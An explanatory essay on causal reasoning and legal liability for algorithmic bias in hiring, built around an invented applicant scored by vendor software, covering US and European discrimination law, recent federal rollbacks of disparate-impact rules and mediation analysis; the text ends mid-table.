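# Causal Understanding as a Basis for Liability and Responsibility for Algorithmic Bias

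## What can cause algorithmic bias, and what does it mean to be responsible for it?

Algorithmic bias is a disparity between groups of people in an automated system's outputs that people judge to be unjustified. Researchers have documented it in hiring, predictions of reoffending, face recognition and health care. The field draws on discrimination law, the moral philosophy of blame, and causal inference, the branch of statistics that distinguishes causation from mere association. All three address the practical problem of deciding who is responsible when a system treats groups unequally.

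An invented case shows the difficulty. Marta, a mechanical engineer, applies for a job at a manufacturer. The manufacturer uses software from another company to score each applicant out of 100, and its recruiters interview only those who score 70 or more. Marta scores 58 and receives a rejection within the hour. The software company is the developer, and the manufacturer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a system to make or inform decisions about people. The developer trained the software on some 200,000 past hiring decisions from its earlier customers, so a high score roughly means that those customers would have hired someone with a similar file. Among the manufacturer's applicants, women reach 70 less often than men.

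### Where bias can enter

The past decisions that software learns from may have been unjust. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with Black-sounding names. Software that accurately imitates such decisions will also reproduce the preference. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias and stress that it persists even with perfect measurement and sampling. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic where in principle none should exist. Diagnosing it therefore requires a view of how things ought to be as well as data.

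Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the best-known case of algorithmic bias in hiring. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that the company trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Engineers removed those penalties but had no guarantee that others would not appear, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team.

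Who is included in the data also matters. If the developer's earlier customers saw few women engineers, the software has few examples to judge them by, and its scores for women will be less reliable. A representative sample does not solve this problem. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group making up 5% of the population can fare worse even when it makes up exactly 5% of the sample.

More data helps only if it measures the right thing. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women, and the gap narrows. Her colleague, who is building a tool to predict the suitability of job candidates from human ratings, tries the same remedy and sees no change. He is using the ratings as a proxy for actual qualification, and more ratings from the same source have the same bias. Marta's software has this problem too, because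 the developer set it to predict whom managers hired, not who did the job well.

The developer removed sex from the files, but they still show a two-year break in employment and membership of a women's engineering society. Either can act as a proxy, an input that is neutral on its face but carries information about a protected characteristic (a trait on which the law forbids discrimination). Even alphabetical order can act as a proxy. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how Toronto-area school boards sorted children into online classes alphabetically in 2020. The boards were slow to find enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian.

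Choices made during training can also cause bias. When groups differ, a developer who tunes a model for the highest average accuracy will tend to favour whatever works for the majority. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), summarising a later version of Suresh and Guttag's list, puts such modelling choices in a separate category called learning bias. For example, after the pandemic led Britain to cancel its 2020 exams, the authorities adjusted teachers' grades with a model that could not predict a top grade at a school where no pupil had ever earned one. Stinson notes that the historical data were complete, so the constraint came from the model. Poor testing lets such faults go undetected. Suresh and Guttag cite two standard sets of test images for face analysis in which darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the faces, so a product could perform badly on these women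 and still score well.

The effect of a difference in scores depends on the cut-off for an interview. Suppose women score only three points below men on average, and most applicants score between 65 and 75. A cut-off of 70 can then produce a large difference in interview rates, while a cut-off of 40 would produce almost none. At the manufacturer, the deployer sets the cut-off, and the developer may never learn what it is.

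People then act on the system's output, often in ways its builders did not plan. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, describes how tools meant to assist with decisions commonly end up making them. Having a recruiter review the output is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Linguistic Triggers* describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés alongside simulated AI systems with racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

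Finally, biased decisions can feed back into the training data. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, by Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, describes how organisations record biased outcomes and reuse them for training, which makes the pattern look normal. Marta's file becomes one more example of an engineer with a career break whom nobody hired, and no record will show how well she would have done the job.

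### What it takes to call something a cause

Women get fewer interviews than men at the manufacturer. This is a correlation between group and outcome, and quite different causes could have produced it. Causal graphs show these possibilities as diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In Marta's case, an arrow runs from sex to career breaks, because more women than men stop work to care for children. Another runs from career breaks to the score, and a third from the score to the rejection. The career break is a mediator, a variable through which one thing influences another.

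Suppose one of the developer's earlier customers advertised through women's engineering societies in a single year and froze most of its hiring that same year. Its records will show that women were rejected more often than men, even if its managers treated every file alike. The year is a confounder because it influenced both the share of women among the applicants and everyone's chance of a job, which produced a link between sex and rejection that is not causal. An analyst can remove this link by comparing men and women within the same year. But if she compares men and women with the same career break, she removes part of the real effect of sex, the part that operates through career breaks. The calculation is much the same in both cases, so she has to know how the hiring worked to tell which of the two she is doing.

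Even specialists can mistake a mediator for a confounder. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, yet four of its six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Binkyte and colleagues present this as confounding, but department choice is a mediator on the usual definition, since sex influenced the choice rather than the reverse. Whether that choice clears the university of responsibility depends on why women made it. A department's reputation for hostility toward women, for example, could have influenced them.

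Confounding in old records can cause new harm when a developer trains software on them. In the freeze-year files, membership of a women's society was correlated with rejection but did not cause it. Software trained on those files would use the correlation to score applicants, so membership would then cause them to score lower.

An auditor can find out what software responds to by changing one thing, keeping the rest the same and comparing the results. This is unusually easy with software, because anyone with access can alter a file and run it again. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen large language models this way, using paired résumés whose names suggested different races or sexes. The race test used 24,024 paired postings per model. Only one model favoured white-coded names, and the direction of the bias reversed from earlier to later generations of models.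 Someone who predicted the bias from the history of hiring alone would have got its direction wrong for some models.

An intervention shows what a change does in general, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular past case, such as whether Marta would have got an interview had some fact been different. Courts using the but-for test similarly ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law.

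Suppose the software takes off 10 points for Marta's career break and 10 for her society membership. If an auditor deletes only one of the two, she scores 68 and still fails. If the auditor deletes both, she scores 78 and gets her interview. On the but-for test, neither penalty caused the rejection, which cannot be right. *Causation in the Law*, an entry by the legal philosopher John Gardner, gives the classic parallel of two arsonists whose separate fires reach a house together, each fire enough to destroy it. One prominent fix to the test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Each fire is then a cause, and so is each of Marta's penalties, because one penalty alone would lower her score from 78 to 68, which is too low to pass.

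Whether Marta would have got the interview had she been a man depends on how much of her history we imagine changing along with her sex. A man with her career break but no women's society on his file scores 68, and a man with neither scores 78. The facts about the software do not determine which man is the right comparison.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose an investigator has established that the two penalties kept Marta from getting the interview and that the developer's training created them. The developer is then causally responsible, meaning that it contributed to the outcome. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), which adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, deliberately defines causal responsibility broadly, so that an actor need only be a cause, not the main one. How much each actor contributed is a separate question.

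Many people who causally contribute to an outcome do not deserve blame for it. The clerk who archived the freeze-year records contributed to Marta's rejection, but she had no reason to foresee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a starker example, in which a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion he could not have foreseen. On Porter and colleagues' account, people who contribute causally are blameworthy only if they could have acted otherwise and foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect.

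Someone can also be blameworthy without harming anyone. Suppose a head of recruitment at another firm buys the same software, reads a warning that it marks down women, and uses it anyway. If no woman happens to apply that year, she has caused no disparity, but she still deserves criticism for her recklessness.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate, pay a penalty or change a practice, and it depends on what the law says. Where discrimination law binds only employers, a developer that knew of the penalties and kept quiet would deserve blame but owe Marta nothing under that law. Conversely, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong at work even if the employer took every care and did nothing to cause it. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability. Gardner's entry gives a more exact account, in which the law usually requires a causal contribution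 from someone but sometimes makes another party, such as the owner of a machine, bear the risk of it.

Responsibility can also be a forward-looking duty to put things right, which political philosophers call remedial responsibility. An engineer who joins the developer a month after Marta's rejection did not cause it and is neither to blame nor liable for it. But if her job is to maintain the scoring model, she is still responsible for removing the penalties.

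### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

Arguments about algorithmic bias often confuse what causes it with who is responsible for it. In 2020, after an image tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Stinson objects that bias can also arise in other parts of a system, and that where it arises is a separate question from who is responsible for it. We can't tell from a skewed dataset alone whether the people who gathered it were careless, and programmers' good intentions are not evidence that a model is fair.

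Amazon built its recruiting tool for itself. If it had bought the same models from a supplier, the bias would still have come from what the models learned from ten years of résumés, but two companies would have had to account for it. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. So it is not well established whether any woman lost a job because of the bias, although its source is.

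Knowing what caused a harm doesn't settle who is responsible for it, but people tend to blame the person closest to the harm. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues grant that she was negligent, but the engineering failures were also well documented. At the manufacturer, the person closest to the harm is the recruiter who confirmed the software's recommendation to reject an applicant.

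An investigator with enough access could in principle trace Marta's score of 58 back to the records of a hiring freeze at a company she never applied to. How far would that settle who is responsible for her rejection, and in which of these senses?

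## What must a claimant prove about causation in discrimination law?

The causal link Marta would have to prove depends on which claim she brings. If she claims that the manufacturer treated her worse because she is a woman, she has to connect her sex to her own rejection. If she claims that a neutral practice keeps women out, she has to connect that practice to a disparity between groups. Neither claim would require her to trace her score back to the hiring freeze.

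Suppose first that the manufacturer is in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, bars employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse on one of these grounds, from disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that the employer can't justify.

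### Treating Marta worse because she is a woman

The leading case on "because of" is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Gerald Bostock, who worked in child welfare for a county in Georgia, lost his job after he joined a gay softball league. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender does so because of sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, applied the but-for test, which changes one fact at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Suppose an employer has two workers, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike. If the employer fires only the man, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing.

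*The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation* recounts that Gorsuch called the but-for test "sweeping" because sex need not be the only reason for a decision, or even the main one. An event can have several but-for causes. When one driver runs a red light and hits another who turned without signalling, both mistakes caused the crash. Likewise, the manufacturer could not defend itself by pointing to Marta's mediocre degree if a man with the same degree would have got the interview.

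Her career break is a poor basis for this claim. The software takes off 10 points for a break in anyone's file, so a man with the same two years out would have lost the same 10 points. The break would be a better basis if the software penalised breaks only in women's files. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire women with pre-school children but hired men with children of the same age, and the Supreme Court held that an employer may not have one policy for women and another for men. A trained model can learn such a policy without being given an applicant's sex, for example by penalising a break more heavily when the file also mentions a women's society. An auditor with access to the model could check for this by adding the same break to different files and comparing the penalties.

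The penalty for belonging to a women's engineering society is closer to a penalty for being a woman. If Marta had listed a mixed society instead, she would have kept the 10 points but still scored only 68, which is too low. On a strict reading of the but-for test her claim fails, because the penalty for the career break, which a man would also have incurred, was enough to keep her out. A woman with the same file but no career break would pass the test, because the society penalty alone would have lowered her score from 78 to 68.

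In 1991, Congress allowed claimants to win under Title VII by showing that sex was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even though other factors also motivated it. The Court in *Bostock* described this test as more forgiving than the but-for test, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Protects LGBTQ and Transgender Employees Against Discrimination*. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, though, the court can declare that it broke the law, order it to stop and award legal fees, but can't award damages or the job. The manufacturer could prove this with a single rerun of Marta's file. The Supreme Court requires but-for causation for many other claims, including age discrimination, retaliation against employees who complain, and race claims under an older statute on the right to make contracts.

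In a disparate treatment claim, the claimant must prove discriminatory intent or motive as well as causation. Software has no motives, so Marta would have to show that the people who built, chose or used it had that intent. Hostility isn't necessary if the rule itself mentions sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into the pension fund because women on average live longer. The Court found this discriminatory even though the statistic was true and nobody bore women any ill will.

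If a rule doesn't mention sex, knowing about its effect usually isn't enough to prove intent. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, concerned a hiring preference for military veterans, almost all of whom were men. The Court required proof that the state had chosen the policy at least partly because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. The head of recruitment who read the warning about the software used it in spite of its effect, so she probably did not commit disparate treatment. A causal audit can defeat a disparate-treatment claim by showing that sex made no difference, but if it shows that sex did make a difference, the claimant must still prove intent.

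### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work, and both excluded Black workers at a higher rate. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991.

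*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department, Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) describes how a disparate-impact claim now proceeds. The claimant must first demonstrate that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

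The requirement to name a particular practice goes back to *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most workers on the lines were non-white and most people in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough to prove the claimants' case unless they identified which hiring practice had produced them. The Office of Legal Counsel adds the practical reason that an employer can't justify a practice nobody has identified.

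Marta could identify hers easily, since the manufacturer interviews only applicants who score 70 or more. Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply for the same post, and 160 of the men (40%) and 28 of the women (28%) reach 70. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The women's pass rate is also only 70% of the men's, and federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio under 80% as a sign of adverse impact. Marta could show all this without knowing how the software works.

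She would still have to rule out the pattern seen at Berkeley. If the 500 people had applied for two posts, and most of the women had chosen the one where few applicants of either sex reach 70, the gap might vanish within each post. Ruling this out requires causal reasoning only about groups and practices, and an ordinary table of applicants is enough for it.

The manufacturer could not defeat her claim by favouring women later in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam that Black candidates failed more often than white candidates, then promoted Black candidates at a higher overall rate. The Supreme Court held that the overall promotion rates were no defence against claims by the Black candidates the exam had excluded.

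Business necessity could well decide the case. The developer trained its software to predict whom managers hired, so the manufacturer may have no evidence that applicants who score 70 make better engineers than those who score 60. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer must validate a selection process that has an adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance. It considers the guidelines unlawful and believes a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The manufacturer would probably lose under the guidelines and win under the Office's standard, and neither outcome would depend on why the software scores women lower.

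Tracing causes is more useful when the claimant has to propose an alternative. An auditor who knew that career breaks and society membership caused the gap could have the developer retrain the model without them and compare the results. If the new model predicted just as well and passed more women, Marta would have her alternative. Someone could also find one by training many versions and keeping the least unequal of the most accurate ones. Either method requires access to the software and its data, which an applicant rarely has.

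### When a model counts as one practice

Title VII normally requires a claimant to show the effect of each practice she challenges. But if she can demonstrate that the elements of the employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An official memorandum on the 1991 Act gives the example of *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which Alabama set a minimum height and weight for prison guards that together excluded about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. Because both requirements were meant to measure strength, a claimant could challenge them as one practice.

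Suppose the software in Marta's case weighs 300 pieces of information about each applicant. The manufacturer might argue that it therefore uses 300 practices, and that Marta must identify which one causes the gap. She could reply that the inputs work in combination, so no single input has a fixed effect. If the software stopped using the career break, it might give more weight to a correlated input, such as age at the last promotion.

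The manufacturer can fairly reply that software is in some ways easier to analyze than a committee of managers, because an auditor can rerun it. If "capable" refers to what is technically possible, every improvement in tracing causes inside a model makes the exception harder to use, and so adds to what claimants must prove. An employer could then benefit from buying a system that experts can analyze but applicants can't inspect. If "capable" refers to what the claimant can do with the evidence she has, an opaque system qualifies for the exception much more easily.

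Marta probably doesn't need the exception for the score itself. Duke Power's intelligence test consisted of many questions, and the Court did not require anyone to show which of them excluded Black workers. A score with a cut-off is also a single practice. The exception matters more when software and people decide together. If a recruiter looks at the score, reads the file, and approves or rejects the applicant without recording why, the claimant may be unable to separate the software's contribution from the recruiter's. She should then be able to challenge both as one process. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion requires proof of specific causation but doesn't mention the exception.

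### How strong the causal link must be

The word "robust" entered this area of law through a housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A non-profit group sued the Texas agency that distributes federal tax credits for low-income housing, arguing that the agency kept Dallas segregated by approving too many credits in mostly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The group showed, among other evidence, that over 92% of the city's tax-credit units were in census tracts where fewer than half the residents were white.

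The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law on discrimination in housing, allows disparate-impact claims. But Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion imposed a "robust causality requirement". A claimant who relies on a statistical disparity must identify a policy of the defendant's that caused it. Kennedy worried that defendants would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits over disparities "they did not create". He suggested that a claim would likely fail if it challenged a single decision about where to put a building, which may not be a policy at all, or if federal law left the Texas agency little discretion, since the agency's policy may then not have caused the disparity.

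Although the group had won the legal point, it lost its case when the suit returned to the Northern District of Texas (2016), where the judge found that it had not proved even the first step of its claim.

Kennedy did not explain what a robust link is, and lower courts have disagreed. The hard cases involve a neutral rule that affects one group more because of an existing difference. In *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the same organization sued landlords near Dallas who refused tenants with federal housing vouchers. Most voucher holders in the area were Black. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, dismissed the claim for lack of robust causation, noting that the organization had alleged nothing to suggest that the landlords' policy caused Black people to be the majority of voucher holders.

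A year earlier the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, had reached the opposite conclusion in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018). A landlord demanded proof of legal immigration status from every adult tenant, and the rule mainly affected Latino families. The trial court had reasoned that the rule affected these families because of their immigration status, not because they were Latino, but the appeals court disagreed. It found a sufficient causal link because the rule made differences in legal status lead to differences in housing, even though the landlord had nothing to do with anyone's immigration status.

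Marta's career break raises the same problem. Women take more career breaks than men, and the manufacturer didn't cause that. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, it could argue that it merely encountered an existing disparity. Under the Fourth Circuit's, it would be enough that the cut-off turned a difference in career breaks into a difference in interviews. The but-for test can't settle this, because the gap in interviews would disappear if either the difference in career breaks or the penalty for them did. Anyone who calls one the cause and the other background is deciding who should bear the burden of the difference. *Pleading for Housing Justice* (Morris-Sammons, 2025) makes a related criticism of the housing cases, arguing that the robust-causality requirement has led courts to analyse disparities without considering their history.

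Kennedy drew the requirement in *Inclusive Communities*, a housing case, from *Wards Cove*, an employment case. The Office of Legal Counsel reads a strict version of it into Title VII, under which the claimant must show, from her first filing onwards, that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than "external factors or other employer practices". On that wording, the manufacturer could argue that women's larger share of childcare is an external factor.

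### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

If the manufacturer were in Britain or the European Union, Marta would have two similar claims. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination arises when an employer applies a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage too, and isn't a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Outside age cases, an employer generally can't justify direct discrimination, so the choice of claim matters a good deal.

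Direct discrimination is easier to prove in Britain than disparate treatment in the United States, because a benign motive is no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people of state pension age swim free. At the time, women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Mr James, who was 61, had to pay while his wife, also 61, got in free. The House of Lords applied the but-for test and found direct discrimination, although the council only wanted to help pensioners. The protected characteristic need not be the sole cause either, as the Lords held in *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999) that a significant influence on the outcome is enough.

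On this approach the penalty for the women's society might count as direct discrimination even though nobody intended it. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice treated a refusal to hire a pregnant woman as direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason. Marta can argue that the penalty also applies only to women if her society admits only women, but the argument is much weaker if men can join. Either way, somebody has to trace what the software responds to in order to discover the penalty.

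The leading British case on indirect discrimination is *Essop v Home Office* (2017). The Home Office required staff to pass a skills assessment before promotion to certain grades. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over had a similarly low pass rate relative to younger ones. Nobody could explain why. The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to establish why the group did worse and why each of them had failed.

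The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale pointed out that nothing in the definition of indirect discrimination requires a claimant to explain why a practice puts a group at a disadvantage. It is enough to show that the practice causes the disadvantage, and statistics will often show this. The reason for the disadvantage can be almost anything, whether biological or social, and need not be unlawful or within the employer's control. One of her examples was that women on average bear more responsibility for childcare.

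Her example settles a point on which American courts disagree. In Britain, Marta could show that fewer women than men reach 70 and that she did not reach it herself, and it would not matter that the manufacturer had no part in how couples divide childcare. The ruling also suits software whose scores nobody can explain, because nobody in *Essop* could explain the test results.

Under the judgment, an employer can still defend itself by showing that a particular claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing for the test or turning up at the wrong time. If Marta had forgotten to attach her employment history, the manufacturer could argue that this explained her score. So it is mainly up to the defendant, which is better placed to do so, to trace the cause of her result. A claim may also fail because the practice is justified. In a case decided with *Essop*, a Muslim prison chaplain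 complained of a pay scale that rewarded length of service. Muslim chaplains had shorter service on average because the prisons paid salaries only to Christian chaplains until 2002. The Court accepted that the scale put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage, but also that it was justified as a temporary arrangement.

In Europe, the burden of proof also shifts to the employer once a claimant proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination. Being rejected is not enough to shift it. Opacity can help the claimant. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements under a system so obscure that employees could not tell what they were paid for, and men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court of Justice held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, a woman need only show that women's average pay is lower across a relatively large group, and the employer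 must then prove that its system doesn't discriminate. An employer who could not explain its scoring software might face the same burden. Under Title VII, by contrast, opacity helps the claimant only if she can demonstrate that the elements of the process are inseparable.

### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Harrold, *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

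The Justice Department made the first major rescission in December 2025, when it removed the disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Its legal argument was stronger than it would have been on employment, because Congress has never written disparate impact into Title VI. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its version (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*), and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

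For hiring, the main document is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which calls the Commission's guidelines unconstitutional. Its central argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done best, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. The Office concludes that courts should impose liability only where a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. If courts agreed, disparate impact would become a way to prove intent, and much of the difference between Marta's two claims would disappear.

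The concern about quotas is real, and Kennedy shared it, but the opinion goes much further than he did. He wrote in 2015 that decades of disparate-impact liability in housing had not had dire consequences. *Griggs* allowed a claim where the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, a finding the Office dismisses as controversial. The opinion can't change Title VII, whose text still contains the three steps and the exception for inseparable elements. As Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims. Marta could sue, but she should not expect the Commission's help. Whether she could also sue the developer is a separate question, disputed in *Mobley v. Workday*. The opinion does not cover age claims, for which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact under another statute.

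The government has gone further in credit. If the software had scored Marta for a loan, her claim would fall under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate. For decades Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test" that allowed claims without proof of intent. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the test and declared that the Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability" (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

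Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in the District of Columbia on 27 May, arguing that the Act itself permits disparate-impact claims and that the Bureau had no power to abolish them. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it now applies to lenders. Both sides are due to finish their written arguments on 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit in the federal district court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

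The wording of the credit statute makes the challengers' case harder. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing largely because the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, a phrase that refers to results. Title VII contains similar wording, but the credit statute doesn't, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects that the Supreme Court may eventually rule that the credit statute creates no disparate-impact liability.

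Housing law is in an intermediate position. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its disparate-impact regulations and leave the standard to the courts. In September 2025 it had already said it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. But disparate-impact liability rests on *Inclusive Communities* and survives whatever the department does, as Kelly (2026) advises landlords in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*. Repeal would make the least difference in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit already applies a causation standard that it considers stricter than the department's.

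The retreat also does not change state law. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general stated in guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, and they promised to keep enforcing them in employment, housing and lending (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

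## How can a disparity be divided among its causal pathways?

At the manufacturer, 40% of the men and 28% of the women score 70 or more. Marta could bring a claim over that gap as a whole, but the companies that have to defend or fix it need to know how much each cause contributes. If most of it comes from the penalty for career breaks, the manufacturer has to show that breaks matter for the job, whereas if most of it comes from the penalty for the women's society, the developer has to fix a fault. Some of the gap may also come from other differences between the men and women who happened to apply. Statisticians call the attempt to separate these parts mediation analysis.

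### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of sex compares two imagined hiring rounds, one in which every applicant is a woman and one in which every applicant is a man. Whatever sex influences changes with it, and everything else stays the same. The natural direct effect changes sex but leaves mediators, such as career breaks, as they would be for men. The natural indirect effect keeps the applicants men but gives them the mediators they would have had as women. A path-specific effect lets the change of sex act only along chosen paths.

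Binkyte and colleagues give the standard formulas. Write P[a, M(b)] for the probability of an interview when applicants have sex a and their mediators M take the values that sex b would produce, with 1 for women and 0 for men. Then:

- Total effect = P[1, M(1)] − P[0, M(0)]
- Natural direct effect = P[1, M(0)] − P[0, M(0)]
- Natural indirect effect = P[0, M(1)] − P[0, M(0)]
- Path-specific effect = P[1 along the chosen paths, 0 along all others] − P[0, M(0)]

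If the manufacturer's male and female applicants differ only in ways that sex itself caused, the total effect of sex is the whole gap, −12 points. Suppose also that giving the men women's career breaks would lower their pass rate from 40% to 33%, and giving them women's society memberships instead would lower it to 34%. The two path-specific effects are then −7 and −6 points, which add up to −13. The extra point arises because about one applicant in a hundred resembles Marta, for whom either penalty alone is enough to fail, and so is counted in both effects.

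The natural direct effect in this example is zero, because the software never receives an applicant's sex. But if an auditor left society membership out of her graph, the 6 points that run through membership would be counted as a direct effect. "Direct" means only that no variable in the graph lies between the characteristic and the outcome, so a more detailed graph can turn a direct effect into an indirect one.

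### Counterfactual fairness

These effects are averages over groups. In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a test for a single person, which they named counterfactual fairness. A decision about Marta passes if it would have been the same had she belonged to the other group. Formally, for a person in group a with file x, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every possible result y and every other group a′,

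P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a).

The "x, a" after the bar means that the calculation starts from the person's actual file and group. An analyst first uses Marta's file to infer the facts about her that sex did not influence, perhaps including her talent. The analyst then changes Marta's sex in the causal model and works out what her file would have been. The society membership would disappear, and so would the career break if Marta took it because of her sex. Kusner and colleagues' definition stipulates that everything sex influences must change with it, so it compares Marta with the man who scores 78, not the one who kept the career break and scores 68.

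The test is very strict because it forbids any influence of sex on the decision, even through a defensible route. A university would fail it if women tended to apply to more selective departments, even if every department treated men and women identically. A developer can pass by using only inputs that sex does not affect, but few facts about an engineer's career would meet that condition. Later researchers, including Silvia Chiappa, applied the test only to paths that someone has judged unfair.

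### A gap made of opposing parts

Binkyte and colleagues simulate hiring decisions to show how a single gap, here between liberal and conservative applicants, can conceal effects that work against each other. In the simulation, liberals do more community service and are more likely to live in a city, and the employer favours both traits. But the employer also marks applicants down for being liberal, and liberals tend to have lower socioeconomic status, which reduces any applicant's chance of being hired.

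| Quantity | Effect of being liberal on the chance of being hired |
|---|---|
| Raw gap (28.9% against 37.3%) | −0.084 |
| Total effect | +0.0272 |
| Natural direct effect | −0.1173 |
| Indirect effect through community service | +0.1349 |
| Indirect effect through residence | +0.0271 |

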